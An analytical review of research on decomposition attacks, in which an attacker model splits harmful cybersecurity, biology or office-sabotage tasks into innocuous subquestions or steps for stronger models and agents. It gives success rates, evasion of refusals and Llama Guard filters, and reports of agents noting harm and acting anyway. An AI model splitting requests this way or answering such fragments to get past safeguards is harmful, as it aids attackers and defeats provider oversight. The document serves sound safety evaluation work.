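| BountyBench | Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 5% |

With GPT-5.5's help, Gemma solved 8 of the 14 eligible CyBench tasks (57%). Of the 29 ineligible tasks, GPT-5.5 had failed 11 and Gemma had already solved the other 18 without help. The 57% therefore measures how much of the gap between the two models the questions closed. Across the whole suite, the help would let an attacker complete 8 more of the 43 tasks (19%).

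On BountyBench, Gemma solved 14 tasks by itself, as many as Opus 4.8 solved when it got the tasks directly. Only three tasks remained on which Opus could show any uplift, and solving two of them isn't enough to estimate a rate. Even a result of 8 out of 14 has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points either way.

The percentages don't show that Opus is the better helper either, because each target had its own list of eligible tasks. Eight CyBench tasks were eligible with both targets, and Gemma solved seven of them with Opus and five with GPT-5.5. Gemma didn't solve any eligible task that CyBench labels as hard, but five of its eight successes with GPT-5.5 were on tasks with no difficulty label.

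The eligibility rule can also make luck look like uplift. Suppose Gemma has a 20% chance of solving a task on each unaided attempt. The chance that it fails three times, making the task eligible, is 0.8³, or about 51%. Three more unaided attempts would then give it about a 49% chance of solving the task. The assisted condition gives Gemma up to three new attempts at tasks it has just failed, so some of its successes might have happened without help. Running the unaided condition again on the eligible tasks would show how many, but the researchers don't report doing this.

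Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result. To solve 8 of the 14 tasks on a second unaided try, Gemma would need about a 25% chance on each attempt at a typical eligible task, and tasks with chances that high are most likely to drop out in the first round.

Records of individual runs also show Gemma using the answers. In one successful BountyBench run, Gemma found the relevant code itself and then queried GPT-5.5 three times. When it tested the first answer, it ran into an unrelated problem with missing software components. It used its second query to get a workaround for that problem, then used the third answer to combine the parts that worked.

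### A refusal the researchers wrote themselves

The main objection to the study is that the refusals the attack got around came from the researchers' policy prompt. A task was eligible only if the target solved it when asked directly, under the provider's own safeguards, so a customer could have given any of these tasks to GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 without an attack.

The attack was also less effective than asking directly. GPT-5.5 solved 23 BountyBench tasks when asked directly. Gemma solved 14 alone and three more with GPT-5.5's help, for a total of 17. Of the 32 CyBench tasks that GPT-5.5 solved directly, Gemma solved 26, either alone or with GPT-5.5's help. An attacker with access to GPT-5.5 in September 2026 would have had no reason to split up these tasks.

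Russinovich and colleagues reply that they included the same policy prompt with every subquestion. If they had included it only with whole tasks, GPT-5.5 might have answered the subquestions just because nobody had told it to refuse. Since the prompt accompanied both, the difference in GPT-5.5's behaviour must come from how Gemma presented the work. They add that the prompt was stricter than the providers' own safeguards, which made the attack harder. They describe the prompt as a measuring instrument that doesn't replace tests of each provider's safeguards.

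This is a good answer to whether the comparison was fair, but it leaves open how well the attack would work against a provider that had decided to block these tasks. Such a provider wouldn't have to rely on a prompt, because it could also train the model to refuse, add filters, or compare questions from the same account. The researchers did prompt the target to consider all the help it had given so far in the conversation, but each question started a new conversation, so the target had no earlier help to consider.

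The objection is weaker for the study's biology tests, where GPT-5.5's own safeguards blocked direct requests but its answers to subquestions still improved Gemma's plans.

### DecompBench

In capability laundering, the target only answers questions. An attacker could also have the target do the work itself, one step at a time, in a system that keeps the results of each step. DecompBench, which *Hidden in Plain Sight* introduced in June 2026, tests this kind of attack. In a Carnegie Mellon University news article, *A Browser Extension for Users, a Stress Test for Developers*, Williams (2026) describes the benchmark as a tool to help developers find out how attackers could split a malicious job across several agents and queries.

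The researchers designed the tasks to be split. They thought tasks from older benchmarks might not divide cleanly, because a single step could still be openly harmful or the sequence could be one that no real attacker would follow. They drew 101 plans by hand as diagrams showing which steps depended on the results of others. Software filled in the steps from a catalogue of 335 ordinary actions, such as reading a database table or posting a message, and GPT-4o turned each completed plan into a single harmful request. After checks, 253 tasks remained.

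The tasks take place in a simulated company with a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat service. Nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records, and the rest involve harms such as data theft, sabotage and harassment. A typical task needs two or three of the company's services.

GPT-4o also acted as the attacker model. It received only the harmful request and a description of the company's systems, and split the request into three to nine steps, six on average. The agent under test received the steps one at a time. The researchers cleared the agent's conversation after each step but left the company's systems as they were, so each step could build on the files and records from earlier ones. Nobody had to combine the answers, because the results accumulated in those systems.

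A task counted as complete only if the final state of those systems passed every check. About three quarters of the checks were fixed rules, such as whether a particular record existed. GPT-4o judged the rest, and its verdicts matched one researcher's on 91% of a sample of 150.

The table compares how seven agents handled whole requests and split ones. A split task counts as refused if the agent refused any of its steps.

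| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

Unlike the capability-laundering study, this one needed no added policy prompt. Six of the seven agents refused most of the whole requests under their default safety settings, so a rule invented by the researchers can't explain the drop in refusals when the requests were split.

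The two most capable agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed fewer split tasks than the smaller models from the same companies. After reading the transcripts, the researchers attributed this to overthinking. Safety training seems to have contributed too. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was 20 points below GPT-5 mini's, and 11 of those points came from extra refusals. Claude Opus 5's was 25 points below Claude Haiku 4.5's, with about 8 points from refusals and the rest from failed attempts.

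These completion rates may underestimate what a persistent attacker could achieve. GPT-4o wrote all the steps in advance and couldn't rewrite one that an agent refused or got wrong. In 57% of the cases where GPT-5 mini failed without refusing, its first mistake came in the last third of the steps. A person watching the work could have corrected many of those mistakes.

### What DecompBench leaves out

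Splitting a request can prevent a refusal, and it can also make the work easier by giving the agent a plan. Qwen3-Coder-30B shows both effects because it seldom refused anything. It completed about 21% of the whole tasks it didn't refuse and 33% of the split tasks it didn't refuse. GPT-4o's plan seems to have made Qwen better at the work, so we can't attribute all of the extra completions to weaker safeguards.

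The benchmark's weak-model control was an 8B version of Llama 3.1 with its refusals removed, which completed none of the 253 whole tasks. It was not tested on the split versions, so the control shows only that the undivided tasks were too hard for a small model. Brown and Jones and their colleagues ran a fairer test by giving their weak models the same split as the strong ones.

An 8B model is also a weak baseline. The unmodified open-weight model GLM-5.3 completed 53% of the split tasks. An attacker with enough hardware could download it, remove its refusals and run the whole job privately. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much uplift the commercial agents gave.

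The effect of splitting also depends on the type of task. The researchers ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, a set of 365 harmful tasks that another group had adapted from existing benchmarks. Splitting those tasks raised GPT-5 mini's completion rate from 33% to 49%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 32% to 45% and Qwen's from 30% to 51%. These gains are substantial, but for the two commercial models they're far below the 68 points in DecompBench, partly because the agents completed many of the MT-AgentRisk tasks without splitting. DecompBench measures what happens when a harmful task divides cleanly, so its results don't show how often real harmful tasks can be divided that way.

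Most of the steps are routine office work, and the agent already has access to the company's systems. An attacker with the same access could do much of the work by hand. The agents here mainly provide labour, whereas GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 provided technical knowledge that Gemma lacked.

### Context-Fractured Decomposition

In *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) also cleared an agent's conversation between steps but kept its files. They were interested in how rarely systems record why a file exists. In the party example, one chat might copy the caterer's dates into a shared planning file, and a later chat could use that file without any record of who asked for it or why.

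The attacker model was a small version of Llama 3 that did not refuse requests. It split each request repeatedly until the pieces seemed acceptable, and the agent carried them out in separate sessions. The attack succeeded if the agent accepted every step and the final files contained what was originally requested.

The 53 tasks came from AgentDojo, a public test set for agents that handle tasks such as email, banking and travel. Many are harmless, such as finding the highest-rated hotel in Paris or adding up a month's spending, and were forbidden only because the researchers had told the agents never to output exact values from the input files. Breaking this rule, like breaking the party assistant's rule about the date, doesn't have to hurt anyone. The success rates measure how often the attack got around an instruction, so they are weak evidence about how agents would treat a dangerous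 request.

For each model, the table compares the attack with the best of five alternatives. These included asking directly, role-play, Crescendo, and Tree of Attacks (TAP), a jailbreak that rewrites prompts.

| Target model | Best alternative | Success rate of alternative | Success rate of split attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tree of Attacks | 58.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Crescendo | 56.6% | 66.0% |
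| Mistral Small 3.2 | Tree of Attacks | 52.8% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Role-play | 35.9% | 36.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Role-play | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | Tree of Attacks | 7.6% | 20.1% |

Lin and colleagues report that the split attack led by up to 28 points, which was its lead over Crescendo on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tree of Attacks did better than Crescendo on that model, and the lead over it was 18 points. On Gemini 2.0 Flash the lead was one point, or less than one task, and on Mistral Small 3.2 the split attack lost by 16 points. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026.

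The attack's success rate fell from 58% to 44% when the researchers allowed only two levels of splitting instead of four. Adding an agent that could stop unsafe actions barely lowered the success rate, from 81% to 79%.

The researchers attribute the attack's success to the breaks between sessions. Testing this would require running the same steps in one continuous session and comparing the results, but they don't report doing so. They did find that Crescendo became less effective as they deleted more of its opening turns. This confirms that Crescendo needs its earlier turns, but doesn't show that the split attack benefits from losing them.

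### Whether the separation matters

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, tested how models respond when the steps share a conversation with the original request. They took 75 cybersecurity questions from a public question-and-answer site. Experts had classified a third as benign, a third as ambiguous and a third as high-risk. They gave eight models each question directly, and also at the end of a prepared conversation that moved from an explanation to a feasibility check, then a limited demonstration, then a request for another version.

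Splitting the requests made the models less helpful. They gave full help in 74% of cases when asked directly and in 57% after the step-by-step conversation. The rate fell for six of the eight models and rose for two versions of GPT-5.6. Full help also fell on the benign questions, from 199 out of 200 cases to 180.

Among the replies that changed from full help to a refusal, 54% referred to something earlier in the conversation, compared with 5% of the replies that stayed fully helpful. This suggests that the earlier turns made some models more likely to refuse. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the final request also differed in form from the direct question. The conversations were fixed in advance, so the result doesn't apply to a method like Crescendo, which adapts to each reply. The result shows that dividing a request into steps isn't enough to make a model comply, and that leaving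 the original request visible can make refusal more likely.

An agent can also miss a harmful combination when it has seen all the parts, so an attacker doesn't always have to clear its history. *SEAM* (2026) presents 600 computer tasks in which the user's instruction and every screen the agent opens are harmless on their own, but facts from different screens together make the action harmful. The agents carried out the harmful action in up to 92% of runs, although they declined when the user described the same harm in one sentence.

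The agents had opened the relevant pages and identified the harm when the researchers asked about those pages. Some noted the conflict in their reasoning and went ahead anyway. A warning stopped them far more often when it appeared in the user's instruction than on a screen.

Together, the two studies suggest that current models react more strongly to a harmful purpose the user has stated than to one they would have to infer. If so, the fresh sessions in the agent experiments help the attacker mainly by hiding the stated goal from the target model, and a split that never mentions the goal might work almost as well in a single session. Testing this would require running the same steps on the same agents, once in a single session and once in fresh sessions.

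## Measurements of why each subquestion gets an answer

The simplest explanation for why a target model answers a subquestion is that the question is harmless and ordinary users, such as the party helpers, ask it too. If this is the reason, training the model on single questions won't stop the attack, because the model already handles them correctly.

The model may instead answer because it lacks the context that would reveal the question's purpose. If the guest of honour had written, "I'm trying to work out when my party is, so which days does the hall take private parties?", the assistant would have had a reason to refuse. If missing context is the problem, a safeguard needs more information, which monitors that remember earlier requests are meant to provide.

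Refusals and filters may also respond only to surface signs of harm, such as alarming words or typical phrasing, and splitting a request removes those signs. An assistant that refuses every message containing "date" and "party" might still answer "Which evening should I keep free?", which would reveal the party's secret date. A better-trained model could refuse that question without knowing anything more about the user.

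Splitting usually removes the stated purpose and the alarming words together, so a count of answered subquestions can't show which of them mattered. An experiment would have to change one thing at a time:

| Test | Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mix subquestions with real users' questions and ask experts to pick them out | The experts can't | The questions are ordinary |
| State the attacker's goal next to an unchanged subquestion | Refusals rise | The model lacked context |
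| Reword a subquestion in alarming terms without changing what it asks | Refusals rise | Safeguards respond to surface signs |

Most of the available measurements are less direct.

### How many subquestions the target models answered

In the biology experiment by Brown and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42% of the subquestions but only 3% of the original questions. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the subquestions and about 1% of the originals. Splitting a question made an answer far more likely, but both models still left more than half of the subquestions unanswered. If every subquestion had looked ordinary, the models should have answered nearly all of them.

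The 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is low partly because the researchers built the set from questions that this model refused. They didn't use GPT-5 to select the questions, so its 1% is better evidence. Both figures also match the share of original questions that the models answered correctly, so they may leave out a few wrong answers.

Some of the refusals probably reflect poor splitting. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, wrote the subquestions. In one of the paper's cybersecurity examples, two of the three are still nearly explicit requests for help with covert data theft, which a model can refuse without extra context.

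The attack can work despite many refusals because it doesn't need every answer. An attacker who asks twelve subquestions, each with a 42% chance of an answer, can expect about five answers. If the refusals were independent, the chance of getting none would be about 0.1%. Real refusals probably cluster on the most sensitive topics, so some attacks will get far fewer answers than others.

Brown and colleagues report that attacks succeeded more often on target models that answered more subquestions. They also tested how much an attacker would gain by jailbreaking the model to answer the subquestions it refused, using Llama 3.1 8B and an easier set of 126 biology questions. The jailbreak got an answer to every subquestion, but the attack's success rate rose only from 84% to 87%. Refusals had therefore lowered the success rate by about three points, and they may lower it more on GPT-5, which is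 likely to refuse a larger share of subquestions.

Refusal rates also vary with the kind of work. In DecompBench, where most steps are office chores, agents refused at least one step in 2–17% of the split tasks. In one of Russinovich and colleagues' software tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 19 of 66 questions from an attacker model, but the researchers' policy prompt had told it to be strict. The idea that subquestions are ordinary questions fits office work better than specialist biology.

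### How well a filter can recognise a subquestion

Brown and colleagues tested whether Llama Guard 3 could tell harmful subquestions from safe ones. They labeled a subquestion harmful if it came from one of their refused questions and safe if it came from a WMDP question, because target models almost always answer WMDP questions. They ran the same test on jailbreak prompts made from the two sets.

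The results are AUC scores. AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful prompts a filter catches against the share of safe prompts it wrongly flags. It equals the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect filter would have an AUC of 1.

| Prompts | Llama Guard 3 as released | After training on the attacks |
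|---|---|---|
| Subquestions | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The released filter was only slightly better than chance on subquestions. For the second column, the researchers trained it on a fifth of the prompts. This favors the defender, because a real provider wouldn't usually have examples from the same attacker model. Even then, the filter ranked a random pair of subquestions wrongly about one time in four.

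A filter can judge harm correctly and still get a low AUC, because the labels record where each subquestion came from. A subquestion taken from a dangerous request can be entirely harmless. A perfect judge of harm would give it a low score, which this test would count as an error.

The rise to 0.76 shows that the wording carries some information about the origin, but it's less clear whether that information concerns harm. GPT-4.1 had rewritten the refused questions, partly to cover new topics, so the trained filter may have learned to recognise those topics or GPT-4.1's style. The researchers also describe the training portion as a fifth of the prompts, not a fifth of the original questions. If subquestions from the same original question were in both the training and test portions, the filter could have recognised the subject from training.

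An AUC of 0.76 can still mean many false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 prompts come from an attack, and the provider wants to catch 90 of them. Brown and colleagues found that at this setting, only 15.6% of the prompts flagged one by one were harmful. Catching 90 would therefore take about 577 flags, 487 of them on the 900 safe prompts, which is a false positive rate of 54%.

The paper's table gives 84% for this case and close to 100% where attacks are rarer. It labels these figures false positive rates, but they are the share of flags that are false alarms. That share rises as attacks become rarer, even if the filter treats each safe prompt exactly as before.

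### Flags during an attack

Glukhov and colleagues ran attacks of about six queries each and counted how often filters flagged anything. Llama Guard 3 would have flagged every original question. The table gives the average number of flags per attack.

| Attacker model | Subject | Decomposition | PAIR jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Biology | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | Chemistry | 0.30 | 2.07 |
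| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.11 | 0.58 |

With Mistral-7B as the attacker model, decomposition triggered about one flag for every three attacks. With Llama 3.1 8B on biology, it triggered about one for every 33. PAIR triggered roughly three to seven times as many flags as decomposition. Some of that difference may come from Prompt Guard, a small jailbreak detector that the researchers ran alongside Llama Guard, since PAIR, unlike decomposition, writes jailbreaks.

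Llama 3.1 8B drew fewer flags than Mistral-7B, but its attacks also leaked less information. Perhaps the most useful subquestions tend to be closer to the forbidden subject, where a filter is more likely to flag them. The two models also differ in how well they use the answers, so this comparison can't confirm this explanation.

These flag rates are far below the refusal rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so a low flag count is poor evidence that a well-guarded target model would have answered. The gap doesn't prove that trained refusals are stricter than filters, because the experiments used different questions.

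### A map of the prompts inside a model

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Brown and colleagues recorded these for Llama 3 8B and plotted them with UMAP, a method that places similar prompts close together on a flat map. Most subquestions landed near the WMDP questions that models answer, while jailbreak prompts landed nearer to the refused questions. Splitting a question into more parts moved the subquestions further into the harmless region of the map.

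This suggests that the model registers the subquestions as harmless, but the map could also reflect topic, length or phrasing. The researchers had attached the original answer options to the jailbreak prompts, so those prompts shared some text with the refused questions, which could explain why the two groups landed near each other.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, give a stronger reason for caution. They trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts using a model's activations. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on prompts like those in training. The researchers then replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, for example by turning a question about making a weapon into one about making bread. Accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points, because the classifiers still labelled most of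 the harmless questions as harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy recovered to 83–100%.

A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the ones with access to the activations. Harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, triggered false positives 40–80% of the time. A clean separation between two groups of prompts may therefore reflect differences in wording. These results don't show that models decide what to refuse in the same way, since a classifier can pick up a pattern that the model ignores.

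### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A model can represent a request as harmful internally and still answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's activations at two points in the prompt. At the end of the user's instruction, the activations grouped mainly by whether the prompt was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the full prompt, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

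The researchers then altered the model's activations. They gave the model a harmless instruction and asked whether it could cause harm. Pushing the activations in the "harmful" direction made the model answer that it could, while pushing them in the "refusal" direction generally left the answer unchanged. This is better evidence than a map because it shows that the harmfulness signal affects the model's judgement. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place.

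Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that jailbreaks suppress different signals. DAN, the role-play prompt, lowered the refusal signal. PAIR lowered the harmfulness signal, and an attack that disguises requests as computer code lowered both. The harmfulness signal usually returned once the model began to write a harmful reply, though it was weaker for the code attack. Chua and colleagues trained models to link the two signals, both when reading a prompt and when writing the reply. This cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks by more than three quarters on two small models.

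Neither study tested decomposition attacks, but researchers could take the same readings on subquestions. If a model registered a subquestion as harmful and still answered it, that would point to a fault in refusal. A low harmfulness reading would be harder to interpret, because it is correct for an innocent question but a mistake for a disguised one. The signal that returns during writing may not help either, because the answer to a subquestion can be harmless in itself. The model would then have nothing harmful to register as it writes, and linking the two signals wouldn't make it refuse.

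### Changing the wording or the purpose

Some experiments come closer to changing one thing at a time. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) removed openly alarming wording from harmful requests but kept their intent. The average attack success rate across ten models rose from 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from 11% to 79% on HarmBench. They did not split the requests, so much of splitting's effect may come from the change in wording alone. But rewording can also make the purpose harder to recognise, which would support the missing-context explanation too.

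In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied the stated intent. Each of their 115 sets contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. They found that small changes in wording, with no change in meaning, could move a model's answer to an ambiguous request from safe to unsafe, which favours the surface-signs explanation.

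Models were also less consistently safe on requests for explanations or troubleshooting than on requests for plans and procedures. Subquestions often ask for explanations, so this weakness may help a decomposition attack. But these tests also used whole requests rather than subquestions. Applying the same design to subquestions, varying intent and wording separately, would test much more directly why models answer them.

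Evidence is mixed on whether models answer subquestions because they lack context. In the conversations tested by Yang, Hong and colleagues, models were less helpful when they could see earlier steps. But CKA-Agent still succeeded on most requests when the target model received the previous subquestions and answers. Seeing earlier subquestions may not be enough to reveal their purpose.

### What it would cost to refuse more

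Refusing more subquestions should reduce what an attacker learns, and some evidence supports this. In the biology tests by Russinovich and colleagues, the attacker model tended to gain less on the parts of the task where GPT-5.5's filters blocked more of its questions. It gained most where the knowledge had many legitimate uses.

The filters may not have caused the difference. The comparison covers only eight parts of a hypothetical scenario, and it uses the number of blocked questions rather than the share of questions that were blocked. The researchers also targeted Grok-4.3, which doesn't have the same strict input filter. Grok-4.3 also added little on the parts where GPT-5.5 added least. Grok may have refused the questions itself, or the attacker model may have had little to gain from any answer.

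The effect on honest users is easier to estimate. If a service received 100,000 specialist biology questions, 100 of them from attackers, catching 90 of those 100 with the trained version of Llama Guard 3 would mean flagging about 54,000 honest questions. The safe prompts in that test were themselves subquestions about biology, so unrelated questions, such as requests for bread recipes, would mostly get through. Students, doctors and researchers would be affected most. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 already left more than half of the subquestions unanswered, and the attacker still gained 12 to 18 points from using it.

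A model can give a limited answer instead of refusing. Uppaal and colleagues scored replies for helpfulness from 0 to 1, with unsafe replies scoring zero. On ambiguous requests, the average across 20 models was 0.48. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.63, though it had written the prompts, which may have favoured it. When a model replied safely to both the benign and the ambiguous version of a request, its reply to the ambiguous version scored only 0.04 lower, so careful answers don't have to be much less useful.

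Vague answers weren't reliably safe, because they often still revealed a useful mechanism or weak point. Replies that redirected the request to a safer task and gave concrete help with it were much less likely to be unsafe. Answering a subquestion this way could withhold the detail an attacker needs while still helping an honest user. But the judge graded each reply alone, so a reply it rated safe may still contain the one fact an attacker was missing.

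## Comparisons of attacker models of different skill

An attacker model needs to work out what information it is missing, ask for it without revealing the purpose, check the answer, and combine it with what it already knows. Most experiments report only whether the whole attack worked, so it takes some care to tell which of these four skills a model lacked.

### Four attacker models with the same target

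Russinovich and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running their hacking tasks with four open-weight attacker models. All four had their refusals removed and used the same supporting software. The table covers the 32 CyBench tasks and 23 BountyBench tasks that GPT-5.5, the target, could solve itself. Of these, the eligible tasks for each attacker model are the ones it failed on its own.

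| Attacker model | CyBench, solved alone | CyBench, eligible tasks solved with help | BountyBench, solved alone | BountyBench, eligible tasks solved with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 18 | 8 of 14 | 14 | 3 of 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 | 0 of 9 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 11 | 6 of 21 | 1 | 0 of 22 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 11 | 2 of 21 | 8 | 2 of 15 |

On CyBench, Gemma-4-31B solved 57% of its eligible tasks with help, and the smaller Gemma-4-12B solved 10%. Differences in which tasks were eligible don't explain the gap. All 14 of the larger model's eligible tasks were also eligible for the smaller one, and with help the larger model solved eight of them while the smaller solved none. The smaller model's two successes were on tasks the larger model had solved alone. If the two models were equally likely to succeed on the shared tasks, the chance of all eight successes going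 to the same model would be less than 1%.

Gemma-4-31B also did better than the other two on shared CyBench tasks. It solved seven of the 13 it shared with Muse-Glimmer-30B, which solved one, and five of the 11 it shared with Qwen3.6-27B, which solved two.

On BountyBench, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of the 43 tasks alone, but only Gemma solved more with GPT-5.5's help. Russinovich and colleagues conclude that two models can be equally good at working alone but differ in how well they use help. The evidence for this is thin, though it may be right. Eight tasks were eligible for both models, and Gemma solved three of them with GPT-5.5's help. Even if the models were equally good at using help, all three successes would go to the same model one time in four. Qwen also solved one of its four eligible tasks with help from Claude Opus 4.8, so it could sometimes use another model's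 answer.

Some of Gemma-4-31B's lead may come from getting extra attempts at tasks it had just failed, since a stronger model is more likely to have come close to solving them alone.

Changing the target made less difference than changing the attacker model. On the CyBench tasks eligible with both targets, Muse-Glimmer-30B solved the same six with either. Qwen3.6-27B solved five with GPT-5.5 and four with Opus, while Gemma-4-12B solved two with GPT-5.5 and four with Opus. Both targets were among the strongest models available, though, so switching to a weaker one might have made more difference.

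### One task, two attacker models

Russinovich and colleagues examined one BountyBench task that Gemma-4-31B solved with help and Muse-Glimmer-30B didn't. In this task, described earlier, Gemma found the relevant code itself and tested GPT-5.5's answers as it went. Gemma needed only three questions with either target.

Muse failed all six of its attempts, three with each target. In the three with Opus, it asked 18, 21 and 27 questions. It kept asking Opus to read project files that Muse could access and Opus couldn't, even after Opus replied that they weren't available. It also asked again about things it had already established.

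Opus refused 19 of the 66 questions, but refusals can't be the whole explanation, since many of the questions it did answer were ones Muse should have settled locally. Muse seems to have been poor at identifying the missing information, because it couldn't separate what it lacked from what it could look up. It was also poor at incorporating answers, because it didn't build on the facts it had.

Muse and Gemma are almost the same size, but they differ in skill at this kind of work. Working alone, Muse solved only one of GPT-5.5's 23 BountyBench tasks, so it might have failed this one even with perfect answers. Giving Muse the three answers that Gemma received would test this. If Muse then finished the task, its earlier failure came from the questions it asked.

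The researchers also used a setting that discouraged the Gemma and Qwen models from repeating words, but left it off for Muse, which may have made Muse's repetition worse. The four models differ in training as well as size, and removing their refusals may have damaged some more than others, so size alone may not explain the difference, even within the Gemma family.

The experiment gives little information about how well the models could hide their purpose, because the supporting software helped them hide it. Before a question left the attacker's machine, the software applied a fixed set of rules to look for task names, protected file locations and openly harmful wording. If it found any, it withheld the question and told the attacker model to rephrase it. Without this check, attacker models might reveal their purpose more often, and the gap between good and bad ones might be wider.

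### Better splits and more subquestions

In their biology test, Brown and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to write the subquestions. They tried to improve this step by training the model on harmless questions only and by increasing the number of subquestions. The table gives the share of the 50 biology questions that the attack answered correctly.

| Target model | Asked directly | Basic splitting | Trained splitter, more subquestions | Change in points |
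|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.3% | 52.0% | 68.8% | +16.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.8% | 65.6% | +12.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 68.4% | 74.0% | +5.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 45.3% | 50.6% | +5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 41.6% | 46.0% | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% | +2.7 |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 82.0% | 81.2% | −0.8 |

The gain on o3 amounts to about eight questions, and the gain on GPT-5 to fewer than three. Each of the smaller gains could be due to chance, although scores on six of the seven targets moved in the same direction. o3-mini left little room for improvement because it already answered most of the questions when asked directly.

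That doesn't explain the small gains on GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where scores had plenty of room to rise. Both models refused more than half of the subquestions, so perhaps better subquestions were still refused. The scores don't show whether training taught the splitter to ask for more useful facts or to ask in a less alarming way.

Training helped only when a strong model answered the subquestions, which rules out the explanation that it simply made Qwen2.5-7B better at biology. In the control, the original Qwen2.5-7B answered them instead. With three, six and nine subquestions, the scores were 29.6%, 31.2% and 32.4% when the trained model wrote the subquestions, and 27.6%, 29.2% and 33.2% when the original model wrote them.

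The main comparison changed both the training and the number of subquestions, so it can't separate their effects. More subquestions can help without any training, as they did in the earlier test with Mixtral-8x22B. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers would have to compare the two splitters on every target with the same number of subquestions.

The timing of the subquestions can matter too. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to direct GPT-5.2 on 12 CyBench tasks, with three attempts at each. The table compares several ways of dividing the work.

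| Method | Attempts that solved the task |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b alone | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b plans every piece in advance | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b passes on the whole task | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b chooses each piece after reading the last reply | 64% |

Planning every piece in advance worked less well than not splitting the task at all. An attacker model that plans in advance has to predict what will be missing, whereas one that reads each reply can check it and change its plan. Both methods used the same two models, so the jump from 28% to 64% can't be due to a difference between models. The jump may partly reflect how many turns each method used, and 12 tasks is a small sample. GPT-5.2 also solved many of these tasks when asked directly, so the experiment measures how well gpt-oss directed the work more than how well it avoided refusals.

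In another test, gpt-oss distributed the pieces of ten hard tasks among separate GPT-5.2 agents. It solved 23% with up to three agents, 37% with ten and 20% with twenty. The drop from 37% to 20% is a difference of fewer than two tasks, but there is no reason here to think that more pieces always help. An attacker model with twenty agents has more results to check and combine.

In DecompBench, the agents' completion rates showed no common trend as the number of steps increased. *Hidden in Plain Sight* warns that longer tasks differ from shorter ones in ways other than length, and that only one task had three steps and only one had nine.

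Splitting a request into more pieces can be expected to help in the biology test, where an extra subquestion can be useless without spoiling the attack, and to hurt in DecompBench, where every step has to work. If each step has a 95% chance of working and failures are independent, a three-step task succeeds about 86% of the time and a nine-step task about 63%.

### When a person makes the split

In the programming test by Jones and colleagues, a person chose how to split the task, and the attacker model only had to alter a program that Claude 3 Opus had written. The test therefore compares attacker models on this last step, not on finding the missing piece or hiding the purpose of the request.

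Refusals may explain why Llama 2 13B did worse with Opus's help than the smaller 7B model, since the Llama models still had their safety training and sometimes refused to make the change. To separate refusals from failed attempts, the last column of the table divides the successes by the share of tasks on which the attacker model didn't refuse.

| Attacker model | Succeeded | Refused | Succeeded when it didn't refuse |
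|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.0% | 45.0% | 18% |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.0% | 83.7% | 25% |
| Llama 2 70B | 42.7% | 1.7% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 0% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.3% | 0% | 31% |

When refusals are excluded, the Llama models rank in order of size. The 25% for the 13B model is based on only about 49 programs, so its lead over the 7B model could easily be due to chance. The refusal rates are also approximate, because the researchers counted any reply that didn't begin like a Python program as a refusal, which would include some badly formatted answers.

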